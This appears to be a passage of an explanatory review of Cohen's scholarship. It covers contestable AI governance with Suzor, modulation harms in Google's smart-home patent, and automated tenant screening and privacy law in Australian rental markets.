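Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that more checks make decisions slower, and mostly regard this as an advantage. They point to Uber, where the co-founder Travis Kalanick held super-voting shares and controlled three board seats. The company grew quickly but ran into a long series of scandals, and in 2017 the board reduced his power. Their argument works for risky launches but less well when a company needs to withdraw a dangerous model quickly, a case they do not discuss. One solution would be to require several bodies to approve a release but let any one of them stop it. A company that slows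 down alone may also lose customers to a less careful rival, which is a reason to put the main duties in law.

Cohen and Suzor give a fuller answer to the worry that well-organised groups will take over. They cite a 2023 study by Yu-Shan Tseng of two online participation schemes, in Madrid and Taiwan, which found that the same group of participants tended to influence the process. They reply that groups will coordinate whether or not the rules allow for it, so it is better to make their influence visible. They would admit groups by objective criteria, let members compete for roles such as chair, and allow them to publish dissents.

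The industry is often the best-organised group. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how industry influence could turn American AI policy against the public interest. Cohen and Suzor expect companies that want more participation to cover much of its cost, but a group that depends on a company's money may hesitate to criticise it. They address this conflict of interest for auditors, but not for the groups. Public funding, which they suggest for incident databases, would be a safer way to support the groups.

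They argue that lawmakers should not readily accept a company's objections based on trade secrets. Governments also withhold some documents, but under published limits that people can challenge. Random audits could check whether companies were refusing requests fairly. This is a reasonable answer for commercial secrets, but it does not cover technical details that could help somebody misuse a model. The public may be safer if the company keeps those details confidential.

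The proposal also leaves some disputes that no one outside the company can settle. Suppose one group wants a chatbot to refuse more requests and another wants it to refuse fewer. Both could be well organised and well informed, and both would get a hearing under contestability. If the law sets a limit, a court can decide. Otherwise the company still chooses, although it would have to defend its choice.

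Nobody has tried the whole scheme at an AI company, and Cohen and Suzor describe their suggestions as tentative. Many of the parts have been used in other fields, such as financial auditing, but this does not show how they would work together. Züger and Asghari (2024), in *Introduction to the special issue on AI systems for the public interest*, present Cohen and Suzor's argument without testing it. Their criteria for public interest AI include deliberation, and they say that development must allow contestation, so they seem to regard deliberation and contestation as compatible.

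Cohen and Suzor call for experiments and for research on how to measure success. Success would be hard to measure because a company that receives few challenges may be making good decisions or may have made challenges too hard to bring.

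## What has Cohen written about technology in people's homes?

Cohen has published a theoretical article about smart homes and is researching rent tech, both of which involve systems that people live with but can rarely inspect or change.

### Modulation and the smart home

In *Modulation Harms and The Google Home* (2021), Cohen and Burdon, one of Cohen's doctoral supervisors, ask how a home full of connected sensors could harm the people in it. Scholars often describe such places in terms of "modulation", the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's name for power that works by continuous adjustment. Burdon and Cohen think these scholars haven't adequately explained why modulation is harmful. Lawmakers need that explanation before they can decide whether to intervene.

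Deleuze contrasted modulation with discipline, which Michel Foucault had studied in prisons, schools and factories. Discipline works inside an institution that has walls and a fixed standard of behaviour. Pupils or prisoners know that somebody may be watching, so they learn to control themselves. Modulation needs neither, because a system keeps measuring what people do and adjusting its response. For example, a landlord who inspects the meter every week and penalises heavy use relies on discipline, while a thermostat that senses who is home, tries a lower temperature and adjusts again when the occupants react is closer to modulation.

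Burdon and Cohen apply the idea to a Google patent document for a system that observes a household through sensors, then suggests household policies or puts them into effect automatically. They argue that whoever directs the flow of sensor data can keep modifying how the occupants behave. The same power can shape what society thinks such modification is for and whether it is beneficial. They identify four harms:

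- Subsumption is the overarching harm and gives rise to the others. Connected infrastructure encloses every place that has sensors, so this shaping of behaviour can happen anywhere.
- Amplification concerns "auto-regulatory norms" that become an unquestioned part of an automated life.
- Vibration comes from the automated ability to prescribe changes in people's affect, roughly their moods and feelings.
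- Alienation consists of subtle denials of access to networks of information.

Burdon and Cohen conclude that Google's sensor-filled home disciplines and modulates its occupants at the same time. They add that this can happen wherever a person is connected to the same infrastructure, so it may continue outside the house.

Like Cohen's work on voters, the article has to explain what people lose when nobody has threatened or silenced them. Its main example, a Google patent document, shows what the company hoped to protect, but Google may never have built some of it. People would also find it difficult to sue over the harms, since they may not notice a "subtle" denial of access, let alone be able to prove it.

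Owners can unplug a smart speaker, but Maalsen, Clarke and colleagues (2026) show in *Implications of tenant data collection in housing* that tenants may have less choice about what a landlord installs. Tenant advocates told the researchers they were worried about cameras, sensors and swipe cards that record people's movements. One described a company that wanted to put methamphetamine detectors in rented homes. Constant monitoring of this kind is not yet widespread in Australia.

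### Why an unbiased tool can still be unfair

Cohen's research on rent tech mostly concerns people who are still looking for a home. In her post for the University of Ottawa, she is sceptical of the industry's promise that automation will make renting more convenient, objective and fair, partly because of products already in use around the world. Some supposedly predict a tenant's "temper control", dishonesty or tendency to hoard, and others infer personality from social media. The industry also has no clear standard for "fairness", so a company can choose a definition that suits its business.

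Cohen argues that it is not enough for engineers to find and correct models that give one group of applicants unjustifiably low scores. Australian renters face high rents and few vacancies, while landlords can choose freely from many applicants. Leases are short, and many tenants don't assert their legal rights because they reasonably fear retaliation. In these conditions, she argues, even a "neutral" model will rationalise an unjust process and spread it more widely.

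Software might flag every applicant who would spend more than 35 per cent of their income on rent. This rule treats everyone identically, and landlords have a legitimate interest in whether tenants can pay. But Cohen points out that low earners can afford only a tiny fraction of the homes available. If every agent in a city used the rule, it would shut low earners out of nearly all the homes there.

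An agent with a calculator could apply the same rule, but software makes it easier to apply consistently to hundreds of people and may leave less room for an agent to make an exception. Cohen traces the imbalance to a long Australian habit of treating land as a way to build wealth, from the colonial seizure of Aboriginal land to recent tax policies that encouraged people to invest in housing. She does not blame the software for the shortage itself.

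### How Australian agents screen tenants

Cohen's post is short and contains no original data. Maalsen and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence in their peer-reviewed study for the Australian Housing and Urban Research Institute (AHURI), a non-profit research body. Lina Przhedetsky, one of the study's 11 authors, and Cohen are both contacts for the call for papers on housing.

The team counted 57 rental products from companies based and operating in Australia in February 2025. They examined two popular application platforms, surveyed about 2,000 listings across 23 postcodes and reviewed Australian and overseas law. They also interviewed 17 people: six from social housing, four from private property management or real estate, three from rent tech companies, and four who were tenant advocates or policymakers.

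Private agents usually look first at whether an application is complete, and software can rank applicants by how much information they have supplied. One property manager said that if three out of ten applications were strong, the agency generally would not chase the other seven for missing information. This can disadvantage renters who are unable to get a reference because a former agent has moved on or they fell out with the agent.

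Next, agents look at rent as a share of income, which the software may show as a green, orange or red icon. The usual benchmark is 30 per cent, though some agents accept 35 or 40. They don't have to disclose their limit, so people can waste time applying for homes they have no chance of getting.

Agents can also sort applicants by factors such as pets, moving dates and length of lease, and one manager estimated that the software had more than 50 such settings. Maalsen and colleagues warn that this flexibility risks proxy discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral factor stands in for a protected one such as race.

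People still make the final decision on rental applicants. In AHURI's *New laws needed to protect renters from data-hungry PropTech* (2026), Maalsen says that companies already use AI and automated decision-making to rank applicants. The study itself is more cautious, reporting that fully AI-driven scoring without human oversight was not yet widespread. One company said it used AI only to compare documents and flag inconsistencies. The details about private screening come largely from two property managers, so they cannot show how common each practice is. The interviews also date from 2025 or earlier, and companies may have added AI features since.

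In New South Wales, a program automatically draws up a shortlist for each vacant social housing home and puts priority applicants above everyone else. Staff must offer the home to the highest-ranked person unless they have compelling reasons not to. Private agents use some of the same information to find the applicant who poses the least risk to the owner. This difference supports Cohen's view that a tool's fairness depends heavily on its purpose, and not only on whether its calculations are biased.

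### The industry's case for standard assessment

Rent tech companies can reply that human judgement is often worse. A property manager told Maalsen and colleagues that racist landlords were rare but still existed. One company suggested hiding applicants' surnames to reduce ethnic discrimination. It also described an income check that would test only whether applicants could afford the rent, so a higher salary would bring no further advantage. Maalsen and colleagues agree that such tools could reduce bias, provided companies design and test them for that purpose.

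In her post, Cohen responds to the general claim rather than these particular proposals. On her argument, hiding a surname may remove one source of prejudice but does not change the landlord's wide discretion or the applicant's weak position. The owner or agent may also meet applicants at an inspection before choosing one.

The case for the income check is stronger. Cohen complains that low earners have to compete with high earners for the cheapest homes, and a simple pass mark would help the low earners who reach it, but not those who fall below. An agent who can adjust the settings might also still sort applicants by salary. The companies' case rests on what they told researchers in interviews rather than on a trial comparing their tools with ordinary selection.

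### What the law leaves out

Cohen finds gaps in tenancy, discrimination and privacy law. Tenancy laws in a few states treat specific practices as unfair, such as inviting applicants to offer more than the advertised rent or banning all pets. She expects new practices to develop too quickly for such rules. Discrimination law protects certain groups and can cover some systemic bias, but not every kind that matters in renting. The Privacy Act also leaves a gap because it exempts small businesses.

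Maalsen and colleagues' legal review supports the point about privacy. Many real estate agencies and most landlords fall outside the Act. Agencies the Act covers may collect what is "reasonably necessary", but no case under the Act has settled what that means for a rental application. Renters can ask these agencies to correct their records, but they have no right to an explanation for a rejection.

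By late 2025, Queensland, South Australia, Victoria and the Northern Territory had passed limits on what landlords and agents may ask rental applicants, although Queensland's had not yet taken effect. Lauer (2026) reports in *AI, privacy, and rental applications* that New South Wales also has reforms to reduce unnecessary data collection. Crotty (2026) reports in *Privacy crackdown puts handling of tenant data under scrutiny* that the national privacy regulator has warned the rental sector and is using new powers to issue infringement notices. These measures mainly protect applicants' information and do much less about Cohen's larger concern, which is how landlords use their power to choose tenants.

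### Software that discourages bad practice

Cohen thinks rental application platforms could discourage unlawful conduct through their design and document unfair practices, both in individual cases and in statistics. A platform might, for example, stop an agent from adding a forbidden question to a form or from inviting higher bids.

Some evidence suggests that design can change agents' habits. One company told Maalsen and colleagues that people in the industry used to feel they had to keep everything. The company's software now deletes about 99.2 per cent of documents, apart from those in current applications. Williams (2026) reports in *Victoria cracks down on unlawful rental applications* that in July 2026 the state's rental taskforce pushed an online platform to revise an application process that did not follow Victoria's latest reforms. A few companies dominate the market, so a change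 to one platform can affect many agents.

Documenting unfair practice would be harder. Agents and landlords are the main customers for these products, and few would choose a platform that collected evidence against them. Cohen's idea also conflicts with the push to delete data, a problem Cohen's post does not address. The Northern Territory requires unsuccessful applicants' information to be destroyed within ten days, and South Australia within 30 days, or six months if the applicant agrees. But an investigator looking for discrimination needs to know whom agents rejected. Platforms could keep anonymous totals instead, though they would have to ask applicants about race to measure racial discrimination.

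### From a human right to duties for a company

Cohen draws a fuller standard of fairness from the human right to adequate housing, which is part of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a treaty that Australia has ratified. The United Nations committee that monitors the treaty interprets the right as covering more than shelter, including security of tenure, affordability and access for disadvantaged groups. Landlords now tend to see tenants as a source of income and risk, but Cohen wants the law to treat renters as people with rights and houses as homes.

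Gilman (2025), an American law professor, takes a similar approach. *The Impact of Proptech and the Datafication of Real Estate* examines five kinds of property technology, including tenant screening algorithms, and argues that their effects may violate the right to housing.

Cohen also wants renters to be able to contest these systems collectively, as she and Suzor proposed for AI companies. A group could bring a complaint that a single tenant would be afraid to make. The group would first need information, because companies rarely disclose their criteria or how they calculate scores, as Maalsen explains in the University of Sydney's *Algorithms now assess rental applications* (2026).

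Cohen has not yet provided a way to turn this broad right into duties for a software company. The treaty binds governments, and a company that sells screening tools does not control the supply of homes, the rent or the final choice of tenant. Her post describes the question as ongoing research, and she does not appear to have published a journal article from the project yet.

Maalsen and colleagues' recommendations suggest what some duties might look like. Software could filter applications by objective criteria such as verified income, but could not rank people with opaque models. It could use only information from a standard form, which would include space for applicants to explain their circumstances to a human reader. Landlords and agents would have to offer a way to apply offline. The researchers also say a ban on automated decision-making in tenant assessment might be necessary until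 wider regulation arrives.

A regulator could enforce rules like these, but privacy and consumer protection would justify most of them even without a right to housing. A duty based more directly on that right might require software to favour the applicant in greatest need, as social housing systems do. Private landlords could then stop using the software, unless the law placed the same duty on them.
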